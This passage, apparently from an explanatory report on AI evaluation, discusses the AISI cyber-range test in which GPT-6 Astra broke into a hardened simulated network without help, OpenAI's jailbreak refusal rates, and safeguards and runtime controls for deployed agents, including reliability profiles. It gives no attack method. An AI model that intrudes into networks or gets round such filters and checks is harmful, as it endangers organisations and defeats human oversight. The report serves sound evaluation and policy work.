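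| Condition | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Measures what the model can do, and leaves open what a member of the public could get it to do |
| No security team watching | Nobody could notice the attack and shut it down |
| A set-up error that gave the models extra access at the start | Leaves open whether they could have gained that access themselves |
| A simulated network | Real networks have different faults, users and equipment |

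The first condition was deliberate and sensible, for the same reason that a tester of capabilities would want the refund agent's payment filter off. The set-up error is a real weakness. If Sol started with the same extra access, its failures show that the access alone wasn't enough to make the network easy. But they can't show whether Astra would have succeeded without it. Rerunning the test with the error corrected is the obvious way to find out.

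The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the result as evidence of a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. The result also fits OpenAI's Critical rating, because breaking into a hardened network without help, by a route nobody had planned, is close to the second ability in OpenAI's definition. It falls somewhat short of a full demonstration because the test had no defenders and included a head start.

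But OpenAI's rating needed an outside check less than any other part of its decision. A developer that wants to sell a model has a reason to rate it too low, but OpenAI had already chosen a rating that brought delays and extra work. An outside test like this would be more useful if a company had rated its model just below the threshold. Readers would also have learned less from a failure by Astra than they did from its success, because one well-protected network might have been too hard.

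OpenAI released Astra because it judged the safeguards sufficient, and the Zero Energy test doesn't address that judgement. OpenAI's evidence includes jailbreak tests in which Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The company added filters and monitoring, and at first restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

Like the refund agent's 20%, the 91.5% is a rate on a chosen set of attacks. The risk also depends on how many people attack the real product, how often they try again, what the filters catch and how much damage a success would do. OpenAI concludes in its post that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no probability for such harm, so an outsider can't compare the conclusion with a numerical limit.

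Other organisations can also act on the test. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*) and to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). This is reasonable advice even for a company that will never use Astra. If attacks become cheaper, the airline should expect more of them, and its old estimate of the hostile share may be too low.

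### What rules ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a detailed rule on outside testing. Developers that have signed it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that access may count as appropriate if it follows best practice, the state of the art, or some more innovative process. The code doesn't specify what a tester should get in each case.

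Charnock and colleagues suggest matching these three standards to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, each with a corresponding amount of information. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in capability would call for grey-box access. They would use white-box access for a step change in what models can do, or when the decision to release depends on the test. This is their interpretation, and a developer could defend one that gives testers less access.

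The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding law. It sorts uses of AI by risk and requires high-risk systems to have record-keeping, human oversight, robustness and a formal assessment of whether they comply. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* objects that none of these requirements measures how reliably a particular agent works once a company deploys it. A bank could have all the required procedures and still not know how often its agent makes a wrong payment.

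American rules require less. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require them to hire any. At the federal level, NIST's framework for managing AI risk is voluntary and sets no minimum score. NIST has also begun an initiative on standards for AI agents, with security evaluations among its priorities.

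Even in banking, where American regulators have long expected firms to test their models, current federal guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. The federal banking agencies issued that guidance, SR 26-2, in April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on how a bank should check and monitor the models behind its decisions, such as a formula that predicts which borrowers will default. Garcia-Lorite and Merino say the agencies left out generative and agentic AI because these systems are new and changing quickly.

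Oddly, the guidance covers a simple statistical formula that scores loan applications but not a language model that discusses the loan with the applicant. SR 26-2 still directs banks to apply their broader risk management to the excluded models. But *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* argues that the exclusion has left no common account of what a regulator expects. It also warns that if an agent causes serious harm before such an account exists, the response is likely to be crude and costly.

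In July 2026, Singapore's financial regulator and several companies published a model for checking agents while they work. Before each action, software checks the agent's identity and permissions and whether the action exceeds a risk limit. This could stop an improper refund that no test had predicted. But it depends on someone having set the right limits, and the software may not be able to tell a $400 refund to a fraudster from one to an honest passenger.

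### Reliability profiles

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes a way to fill the gap. It is a working draft from September 2026, and its lead author, Mike Hsu, used to head the agency that supervises America's national banks. A profile makes a claim about one installed agent, which an outsider can test and find false. The claim has four parts, and for the refund agent they might be:

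| Part of the claim | For the refund agent |
|---|---|
| How independently it acts | Pays without human approval, within limits that software enforces |
| Where it works | Refund claims on this airline's bookings, through the website |
| What it may and may not do | May look up bookings, pay up to $500 and pass on cases; may not change bookings or reveal another passenger's details |
| What contains it | The payment limit, the outgoing message filter and a log of every action |

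Changing one part can change the level of risk and the tests the agent needs. Suppose the airline makes an employee approve every refund. The draft counts this as real human approval only if the records show that people take time to decide and sometimes reject or edit what the agent proposes. If they approve everything in two seconds, the profile has to describe the agent as more independent. To test the employee as part of the system, a tester can insert wrong proposals, with the payments blocked, and count how many the employee catches.

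The draft has three levels of assurance. At the first, the company compiles the profile from its own documents and settings without running tests. At the second, the company tests the agent in its own environment. At the third, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. Each of the claim's four parts gets its own level, and the whole profile gets the lowest of these, so an airline couldn't pay for an excellent outside test of its message filter and then describe the entire agent as independently verified.

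Results from different companies are not necessarily comparable, because each company tests in its own environment. The draft has a separate comparison label, which requires an independent assessor to run the agents in a shared environment with hidden test cases. These tests may be less realistic for any one company, so the label doesn't raise the level of assurance.

The profile has floors, which are conditions that the agent either meets or fails, and it lists the other measurements separately, with no overall score. An agent that fails a safety floor can't get a profile, however well it does on average. For example, if the airline sets a floor of no leaked passport details, an agent that decides 99.9% of claims correctly but leaks one passport number still fails.

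Floors work better than a single score for harms that the airline would never accept. They also don't require an estimate of how many passengers are hostile or what a leak would cost. But floors can't replace the loss calculation for common, cheap errors. The airline has to accept some wrong decisions, and how many depends on what they cost and how they compare with the alternative, since employees make mistakes too.

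The strictness of a zero-failure floor also depends on the number of tests. An agent that leaks details once in 1,000 conversations would probably pass 520 tests, so a company that wants to pass could run fewer tests. The draft requires the test plan to state the number of runs and the minimum results, but it doesn't specify how many runs a serious risk requires. A regulator that adopted these floors would also have to set that number, or two companies could meet the same floor with very different amounts of evidence.

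Profiles also expire. In the draft's two worked examples, they last a month, or until a material change to the model, its tools or its controls. The airline would know when it had changed the payment limit, but it might not know when the developer had changed the model without changing its name, so it could keep relying on an expired profile.
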